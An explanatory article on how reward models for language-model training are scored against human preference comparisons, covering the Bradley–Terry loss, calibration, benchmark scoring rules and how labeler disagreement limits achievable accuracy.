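# Accuracy and Variance of Reward Models on Human Preference Comparisons

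## What a reward model is and how its accuracy is counted

A reward model is a machine learning model, usually built from a large language model, that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses people prefer, using comparisons that each consist of one prompt, two responses and a human label marking the better response. They then use the scores as a substitute for human judgment where asking a person about every response would cost too much, above all in training chatbots. The usual measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of comparisons not used in its training where it gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

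### Collecting comparisons

Much of the current method goes back to an OpenAI project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. A labeler first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The team published 64,832 such comparisons, most of them labeled by only one person.

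In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to the much wider range of requests that customers typed into OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers label replies while chatting with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate dataset, the more harmful one. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Each remaining label is therefore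 one bit of information, which records the worker's choice but not the strength of the preference.

### The scoring layer and its uses

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). For each token it computes a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a scoring layer (also called a linear head). The scoring layer computes the score by multiplying each number in the list for the response's final token by a weight and adding up the results. In *Lecture 2* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert calls this the most common implementation. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, the list has 4,096 entries, so the scoring layer has only about 4,096 weights. Those weights start at random values, while the rest of the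 network starts from a model that can already summarize.

The design has changed little since. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes reward models that output a single score as still the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) builds a reward model for images by adding a single linear head to Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and training it on around 5 million pairs of human votes.

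Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the language model drifted far from its starting point, because they had trained their reward model on only a narrow range of summaries.

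A simpler use, best-of-N sampling, needs no further training. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) name another use, filtering training data, in *RewardBench 2*, a widely used test of reward models.

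### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

To train on comparisons, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about a person's choice. Nearly all take this rule from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each contestant a positive strength $p$, and the chance that contestant 1 beats contestant 2 is $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. A contestant of strength 3 has a three in four chance of beating a contestant of strength 1.

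A neural network produces numbers that may be negative, so one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_1}$ then gives, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer the first response. The prediction counts as correct if the labeler preferred the first response and as an error if the labeler preferred the second.

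The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same 69%, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0.

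Training adjusts the weights of the network to make the observed human choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the algorithm lowers its average over the training comparisons. In the example the loss is 0.37 if the labeler preferred the first response and 1.17 if the labeler preferred the second. This is the ordinary loss for a classifier with two classes.

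The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about people's preferences, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It scores all responses to a prompt on a single scale. If a group of labelers mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce those majorities, so the reward model will get at least one of the pairs wrong.

### Pairwise accuracy

For a set of N comparisons, *Cheems* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese-language reward models, writes the accuracy as

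$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(r_w^{i} > r_l^{i}\big),$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A reward model that puts the preferred response on top in 700 of 1,000 comparisons has an accuracy of 70%.

When two responses get the same score, the formula above counts the tie as an error, whereas *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, gives half a point. Ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, but the rule matters for a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A model that gives every response the same score has an accuracy of 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

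Each comparison has two responses, so scores unrelated to human preference rank the preferred one higher half the time. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%, and an accuracy of 70% is 20 points better than guessing. When the task is to find the best of four responses, as in RewardBench 2, chance is 25%. Plausible measures of quality can do no better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues ranked summaries by the probability a language model assigned them, and on pairs written by their best kind of model, this ranking agreed with labelers at most 50% of the time. Their reward models reached 62% on such pairs.

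Accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference between two scores, so a margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a margin of 5. The training loss also depends on the size of the margin. Its average over comparisons outside the training set is called log loss, and lower values are better.

| Score of preferred response minus score of the other | Predicted chance of the human choice | Counts toward accuracy as | Log loss |
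|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | correct | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 69.0% | correct | 0.371 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | correct | 0.688 |
| −0.01 | 49.8% | wrong | 0.698 |
| −5 | 0.7% | wrong | 5.007 |

The two middle rows, with margins of 0.01 and −0.01, are nearly the same prediction and have nearly the same log loss, but one counts as right and the other as wrong when measuring accuracy. A small disturbance in the scores can therefore flip comparisons with margins near zero from right to wrong while barely changing the log loss. Log loss is instead sensitive to confident mistakes. The single mistake in the last row adds as much loss as 13 correct predictions at a margin of 0.8.

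### Calibration

Log loss depends on both how well a model orders the responses and its calibration, meaning how far its probabilities can be trusted. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, explain calibration with weather forecasts. Among the days when a calibrated forecaster gives the same chance of rain, the fraction with rain matches that chance. Similarly, if a reward model is calibrated, people prefer the higher-scoring response in about 70% of the comparisons where the model gives it a chance of about 70%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. Researchers often summarize calibration as an expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by probability, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, giving fuller bins more weight.

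Multiplying every score by ten changes a reward model's calibration but not its accuracy. The gap of 0.8 becomes 8 and the predicted probability rises from 69% to 99.97%, but the order within each pair stays the same. Scaling scores down can correct overconfidence in the same way. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) does this for language models that judge pairs of texts, without changing any of their choices.

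Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be more accurate, though the link was weaker for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score gap and found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident: they were right more often than their scores implied. Some newer papers measure calibration error after correcting the model's scores, so their low errors don't describe the original model. For example, *WildReward* (2026) reports an error under 3% after fitting a two-parameter rescaling of the score gaps on half of the test comparisons.

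### Training, validation and test sets

A network with billions of weights can memorize labels, so its accuracy on the comparisons it was trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set reserved for the final measurement. Bai and colleagues normally trained on 95% of their comparisons and tested on 5%, but they switched to 65% and 35% to study calibration, which requires enough comparisons in every bin.

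How comparisons are divided among the training, validation and test sets matters, as well as how many go into each. If a labeler ranks nine responses, the 36 resulting pairs share a prompt and reuse the same nine texts. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling such pairs into the training data as if unrelated made the model overfit within a single pass. They instead processed all pairs from one prompt together, which improved both accuracy and log loss on the validation set. They also split the data by user, so that no customer whose prompts were in the training set appeared in the validation or test set.

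A validation set is no longer a neutral test of a model once it has been used to choose that model. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates (the size of the training steps) and then between three and ten seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, here the order of the comparisons and the starting weights of the scoring layer, both of which the team found to affect the result. They kept the reward model that did best on one part of the validation data. Its top score is partly due to luck, so a model chosen this way will on average have too high an accuracy on the data used to choose it. They set aside 1,913 validation posts for choosing models during development and left those posts out of their published evaluations. Published work does not always distinguish "validation" from "test" data, so a "validation accuracy" may or may not come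 from data that helped to choose the model.

### What moves a reported accuracy

Researchers measure accuracy to see the effect of a better model or more data, and this effect is often small. In the summarization project, doubling the number of training comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. Four other things can change the measured accuracy by as much or more.

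A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which comparisons are scored. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy only with respect to a given distribution of response pairs. A pair is easier to judge when one answer is careful and the other careless than when both are good answers from the same model. Human disagreement also lowers accuracy, because a model cannot reliably match a label that the next person would have reversed. The number of comparisons matters too, since one more correct prediction adds a full percentage point in a test set of 100 but only a hundredth of a point in a test set of 10,000. Finally, accuracy varies between training runs, because the same recipe with a different seed produces a different reward model.

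## How the choice of comparisons changes the accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models on summaries from several policies (language models that produce responses) to measure how much accuracy depends on the comparisons. Both summaries in a pair came from the same policy, so a reward model could not score well just by identifying the better policy. The table shows how often their two reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labelers. The last column shows the agreement rate for a rule that always picks the longer summary.

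| Policy that wrote both summaries | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, trained on human-written summaries | 65.8% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B, trained on human-written summaries | 67.5% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B, trained further with human feedback | 57.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B, trained on and summarizing news articles | 64.8% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

Between the second row and the third, accuracy falls by ten points for the smaller reward model and seven for the larger one. The standard errors are only one to two points, so chance is unlikely to explain these drops. More likely, reinforcement learning had already pushed the policy toward summaries that reward models score highly, so both summaries in a pair tend to be good.

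The same reward models did far better on some pairs that the team constructed and far worse on others. When one labeler edited a summary to improve it and another labeler compared the two versions, the 6.7B model agreed with the second labeler 76.7% of the time. Agreement was 80.2% when the edit lengthened the summary and 65.5% when it shortened it. The 1.3B model scored a post's own title higher than the title of a random post from the same forum in 98.8% of cases. But on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, it scored only 34.3% of the human-written summaries higher than the same summaries with a pointless "What should I do?" added at the end.

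### Labeling batches and the labeler's confidence

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on OpenAI's published comparisons, starting from the open Pythia language models. They measured validation accuracy separately for each batch, a group of comparisons that OpenAI had sent out for labeling together. Their 1B model was right on 62.8% of all validation comparisons, but its accuracy was only 50.8% on batch 11, about the same as guessing, and 77.1% on batch 13. The 6.9B model's accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 77.1% across batches.

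The choice of batch can change which model looks best. The 6.9B model beat the 1B model by 14.5 points on batch 11 but lost to it by 2.6 points on batch 13, so testing only on batch 13 would have made the smallest model look the most accurate. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since accuracy measured on a small batch is imprecise.

Part of the explanation is the mix of policies. The training set contains 47 different pairings of policies and the validation set 241, so the reward model is tested on many pairings it never saw in training. Huang and colleagues therefore treat validation accuracy on this dataset as a measure of how well a reward model generalizes. Holding out a random share of the training comparisons would have been an easier test. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose "what seemed best at the time". By their count,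 more than a third of the training labels came from comparing an early 1.3B model with either the human-written summaries or itself.

Accuracy also depends on how sure the labeler was. These are the results of the 6.9B model for each mark on the labelers' nine-point scale:

| Labeler's mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

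The accuracy figures make more sense if the labelers' confidence scale has two sides, with 1 meaning that one summary is clearly better, 9 that the other is, and the middle that the labeler can hardly choose. On that reading, accuracy is about 58% when the labeler was nearly undecided and 76% to 80% when the labeler was sure. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and were surprised that accuracy was so high there.

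### Always picking the longer response

People often prefer longer responses, so always choosing the longer one can beat chance. The accuracy of this length rule is a better baseline than 50%. In the first table, the 1.3B reward model is 11 points above the length rule on the first row but only about 2 points above it on the last two. Its 64.8% on news summaries is therefore a weaker result than its 65.8% on Reddit summaries, even though the two accuracies are only one point apart.

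The accuracy of the length rule varies widely between datasets. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) reports results on two sets of human labels. The rule was right 52.4% of the time on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons of Bai and colleagues, and 70.0% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of about 3,300 comparisons labeled mainly by graduate students. These figures exclude pairs on which the rule made no choice, which were 11% of the first dataset and 5% of the second. A reward model with an accuracy of 70% would have learned a good deal about human preferences in the first dataset, but would have done no better than the length rule in the second.

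Some tests control for such shortcuts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses pairs at three levels of difficulty. In the hard pairs the worse answer is more elaborate, in the normal pairs the two answers match in style, and in the easy pairs the better answer is more elaborate. A model that simply rates elaborate answers higher would do well on the easy pairs and fail on the hard ones.

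### Scoring rules

Researchers can get different accuracies from the same responses and labels, for example by treating ties differently. Labelers may call two responses equally good, which leaves the reward model with no right answer to predict. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons are ties and the model is right on 560 of the other 800. Its accuracy is 70% if the researchers drop the ties, 66% if they give half a point for each, and 56% if they count them as errors. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on edited summaries, they left out comparisons that the labeler had marked as uncertain.

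Filtering by confidence has a similar effect, because it removes the comparisons that are hardest to predict. The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B model would rise from 68.9% to 76.5% if they kept only the comparisons with a confidence mark of 9. Such a figure can be useful, but it covers only comparisons where people had a clear opinion.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers separate the test data from the training data. Stiennon and colleagues held out whole posts, and Ouyang and colleagues held out whole users. Holding out labelers would make the test stricter in another way, since the model would have to predict the choices of people whose labels it had never seen. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that some of the models that did well on older test sets had trained on the training portions of the same datasets, while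 others had not. This gave the first group an advantage that might disappear on new data.

The total score on a test with several parts depends on how much each part counts. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has six domains with between 102 and 495 prompts each, and its total is the plain average of the six domain scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model used as a judge, scored 77.2% on this average, slightly higher than the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7%. If every prompt counted equally, QRM-Gemma would have scored higher, by about 83% to 79%. It did better than Gemini in the three largest domains but scored only 37.2% on following precise instructions, a domain with 160 prompts.

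Language models that read both responses and pick the better one may favor whichever comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for legal questions, therefore presents each pair in both orders and averages the two results, so a judge that always chose the first response would score exactly 50%. Reward models that score each response separately do not need this correction.

### How the main benchmarks work

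Researchers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which are public test sets with fixed scoring rules. Four benchmarks show how much these rules differ.

| Benchmark | What decides the better response | Chance | How the main score is formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly how the pair was built | 50% | Weighted average of five sections |
| RewardBench 2 | Checks by programs, language models and people | 25% in five of the six domains | Plain average of six domains |
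| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | Votes by users | 50% | Share of all votes, without ties |
| RMGAP | How the prompt was written | 50% for pairs, 25% for the best of four | Separate scores for pairs and best of four |

**RewardBench**, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,985 comparisons in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In most comparisons, one response is better by design. For example, the benchmark pairs correct code with buggy code, and an answer by GPT-4 Turbo with one by the much weaker Alpaca 7B. A fifth section averages the results on four older test sets, which together have about 17,000 comparisons. It counts half as much as each of the other sections because its labels are noisy and its tasks are loosely defined.

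These weights strongly affect the final score. The older test sets include 9,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, which make up 45% of all comparisons in the benchmark but count for less than 3% of the final score. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best model in the 2024 paper, scored 89.0% overall but only 74.3% on the older sets. Without those sets, its overall score would have been 90.8%.

RewardBench no longer separates the best models well. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that scores are close to saturation and that the benchmark's design favors reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4. In the comparison in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before it judges had the top score on the chat section, 95.3%. ArmoRM had already reached 96.9% on that section in 2024.

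Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of the six domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four. These domains test whether it can spot factual errors, check whether a response follows instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", grade mathematics, judge when a request should be refused, and notice answers that miss the point of the question.

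The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The gap in scores between correct and incorrect answers should also be wider than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The score for this domain combines both requirements, so it is not a simple accuracy.

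Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score in the original paper of June 2025, at 77.2%. Later scores reported under the benchmark's name often come from a different set of questions. In September 2026, *JEV-as-a-Judge* reported 75% for GPT-6 on a sample of 100 prompts and warned that this was not the official evaluation. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out the Ties domain and used 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method, which left 1,263 prompts for the test, including only 60 of the 160 on precise instructions. Neither result shows whether a model has beaten the 2025 record.

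*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces **Preference Proxy Evaluations**, a benchmark that uses votes from real users of the website Chatbot Arena, who type a question, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. It includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 people, covering 20 language models and more than 121 languages. The accuracy calculation excludes ties. A separate part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program can check whether the responses are correct.

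Scores on the human votes were low. In October 2024 the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%, and a group of language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. Always picking the longer response scored 59.8%, better than five of the reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3%. But on the votes where the shorter response had won, the length rule fell to 6.1% and Nemotron came first with 62.7%. Nemotron's low total may therefore be due more to its not favoring longer responses than to poor judgment of answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses both parts of the benchmark.

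**RMGAP.** *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is based on the idea that the best answer depends on who is asking. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differ in style, such as how formal, technical or detailed they are. A language model then rewrote the question in four ways, so that each version calls for a different answer. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers suits a long, casual one. The benchmark tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the answer that fits the prompt. Nobody voted on the answers, but Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the questions by hand. The highest accuracy among 24 reward models was 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% when choosing among all four answers.

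*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also tests whether models can adapt to different people, and finds that even the best one, Gemini-3-Flash, scores below 76% in every domain.

### Why scores from different tests cannot be compared

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely with the comparisons used to test it. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 89.0% on RewardBench, 66.5% on RewardBench 2 and 60.6% on the human votes of Preference Proxy Evaluations.

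Part of the difference comes from the format. To choose the best of several responses, a reward model must rank the right one above every rival, and it gets no credit if it ranks even one rival higher. On *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counseling conversations, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 83.7% on pairs and 60.9% when it must find the best of several responses. On RMGAP, the same model scores 70.0% and 49.2%, respectively.

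Accuracy on pairs and on the best of four still differs after adjusting for chance. On RMGAP, 70.0% on pairs is 40% of the way from chance (50%) to a perfect score, while 49.2% on the best of four is 32% of the way from chance (25%).

No fixed correction for difficulty would work either, because models rank differently on different tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored higher than the smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 (75.8% to 73.1%) but lower on the human votes of Preference Proxy Evaluations (56.6% to 62.4%), where even the length rule beat the larger model. If the tests differed only in difficulty, the two models would have kept their order. The tests measure different abilities, so a difference between two accuracies can be attributed to the models only when both were scored on the same comparisons, with the same labels and scoring rules.

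## How human disagreement limits the accuracy a model can reach

If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other, a model that always predicts the majority choice will get one label in five wrong. No reward model can avoid these errors, because its input does not identify the labeler. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on a set of comparisons. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they usually report labeler agreement instead, which is how often two people give the same label to the same comparison.

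### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening does not guarantee higher agreement.

Human agreement, like reward model accuracy, depends on which pairs are compared. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization, two labelers agreed on 68.6 ± 1.7% of pairs of summaries written by a small model and on 60.4 ± 5.9% of pairs written by a larger model trained with human feedback. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest.

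Some newer datasets report higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For two equally common labels, unweighted kappa equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate, so 72.6% agreement is a kappa of only 0.45. Weighted kappa treats small differences in the strength of a preference as minor, so the HelpSteer3 figure cannot be converted into an agreement rate.

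The HelpSteer3 figure is also high because of filtering. Three to five people labeled each comparison. The team kept the three labels closest to each other and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings. Figures like these measure agreement among the labels that remain after filtering, so they overstate how often two people agree on a new pair.

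### Why agreement is not the ceiling

A model can match labelers more often than they match each other, because it can give the majority answer every time, while each labeler sometimes gives the minority answer. If labelers agree with each other 73% of the time, a model's accuracy can therefore exceed 73%, although people often treat the agreement rate as the ceiling.

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses. Two random people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The best predictor picks the more popular response and matches a random person's label with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. With an 80–20 split, two people agree 68% of the time, but the best predictor is right 80% of the time.

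To extend this to a whole set of comparisons, let $d=|2p-1|$ be the majority's lead, which is 0.6 for an 80–20 split. For each comparison,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

If the average agreement is $a$, the average of $d^2$ must be $2a-1$. The ceiling $C$ depends on the average of $d$ itself. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than $d^2$, so the ceiling is at least $a$. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$. Together these give

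$$a \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which means the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if people are unanimous on 45.2% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if every comparison splits people 83.6% to 16.4%.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same effect in simulations. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random according to known probabilities, and a simple model learned from their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, which corresponds to about 58% agreement. The model's kappa with them was about 0.35, or 67% to 68% agreement, compared with a maximum of 70% under the formula. The model could exceed the annotators' agreement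 even when they had different standards, but not when it lacked too much of the information they used.

The formula assumes that each label comes from a person drawn independently from one population, and that there are no ties. Labels are no longer independent when labelers discuss the comparisons. The OpenAI researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The agreement rate must also be measured on the same kind of comparisons as the test. A model given information about each labeler could predict individual tastes and exceed the ceiling.

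Narrowing the range requires several labels per comparison, because they show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in a few. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) plots the share of annotators on the majority side for several datasets. In one dataset, most comparisons had a single label, so the researchers could use only a small subset. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends analyzing the pattern of disagreement and giving confidence intervals when reporting agreement.

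### Models that match labelers better than labelers match each other

The table applies the formula to the four sets of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labelers agree | Range for the ceiling | Labeler agrees with a group | 6.7B reward model agrees with a labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, trained on human-written summaries | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 68.6–80.5% | 74.4 ± 2.0% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |
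| 6.7B, trained on human-written summaries | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 70.8–82.2% | 73.1 ± 2.9% | 69.7 ± 1.1% |
| 6.7B, trained further with human feedback | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 60.4–72.8% | 66.0 ± 7.6% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |
| 6.7B, trained on and summarizing news articles | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 66.9–79.1% | 74.5 ± 6.8% | 66.5 ± 1.3% |

In the first row, the reward model matched labelers 70.8% of the time, 2.2 points above the rate at which labelers matched each other. The difference could be chance, but a real difference would not be surprising. A model trained on labels from many people can learn what most of them prefer, and so predict a labeler's choice better than another single labeler does.

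Groups of labelers have the same advantage, because a majority vote cancels some of the minority answers. When people split 80–20, the majority of three people picks the more popular response 89.6% of the time and so matches a fourth person's label 73.8% of the time, compared with 68% for a single person. Groups agreed with a labeler more often than single labelers did in all four rows, although the last two rows are too imprecise to be strong evidence.

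A group's vote is a prediction, so the ceiling must be at least as high as the group's true agreement rate. If the comparisons with several labels are typical, this narrows the range in the first row to roughly 74% to 81%. The reward model had probably not reached the ceiling, then, even though it did as well as a single labeler.

The ceiling is higher when the test labels are majority votes, because a vote is easier to predict than one person's choice. In OpenAI's training data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Accuracy measured against majority votes is therefore not comparable with a ceiling calculated for single labels.

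### The claimed ceiling of 60% to 70%

Lambert and colleagues wrote in their RewardBench paper that older test sets, such as OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, have "ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%" because annotators disagree. They cite *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which reports about 60% to 70% agreement between annotators but does not call this a ceiling. By the formula, 60% agreement allows a ceiling of up to 72.4%, and 70% agreement allows up to 81.6%.

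Lambert and colleagues' own results contradict the claim. On the 9,000 summary comparisons, two reward models scored 73.2% and a third scored 76.7%. On the 6,192 helpfulness comparisons, one model scored 75.7%. With this many comparisons, chance cannot explain scores more than five points above the supposed maximum. Training on other comparisons from the same datasets cannot explain them either, because it can teach a model what the labelers tend to prefer but not the random part of a new label. A model could exceed the true maximum only if test labels had leaked into its training data.

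The formula also gives the minimum agreement between labelers that a model's accuracy implies. If a model can reach 76.7% on the summary comparisons, two labelers must agree on at least 64.3% of them. This minimum does not apply to agreement between two different populations, such as the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers that Wang and colleagues cite for Anthropic's data.

### How label errors lower a measured accuracy

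Labelers also make mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or missing a factual error. Suppose a model picks the better response with probability $A$, and a share $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random. The model matches a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$A(1-e) + (1-A)e = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A-0.5).$$

Random label errors pull every measured accuracy toward 50%. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 74%, and with 20% wrong, as 68%. Differences between models shrink too. Two models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% would appear four points apart at the 10% error rate and three points apart at 20%.

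This holds only if the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors. If tired labelers pick the longer response without reading, and the model has also learned to score longer responses higher, the labelers' mistakes will raise the model's measured accuracy.

If every comparison had a correct answer and all labelers made independent errors at the same rate, we could calculate the error rate from the agreement rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses this kind of relationship to study accuracy against true labels, which researchers cannot observe. Agreement of 72.6% would mean 16.4% of labels are wrong, and a perfect model would score 83.6%, the top of the range calculated earlier.

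### Careless labels and differences in taste

An agreement rate does not show why people disagreed. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable across annotators. Any of these properties can lower agreement.

How to interpret a model's accuracy depends on why people disagree. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues scored 72.4% on labels from their training labelers, who agreed with each other at almost the same rate, 72.6%. If that agreement rate also holds for the test comparisons and all disagreement comes from random mistakes, the models pick the truly better response about 83% of the time and could still improve substantially. If people are instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split by taste on the others, the models are right on more than 99% of the unanimous ones, and the others have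 no majority preference to predict.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that taste explains more of the disagreement than mistakes do. They examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found opposing preferences on 39% and 24% of comparisons, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Then they read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, which could overlap:

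| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Deciding why people disagreed is itself a judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6.

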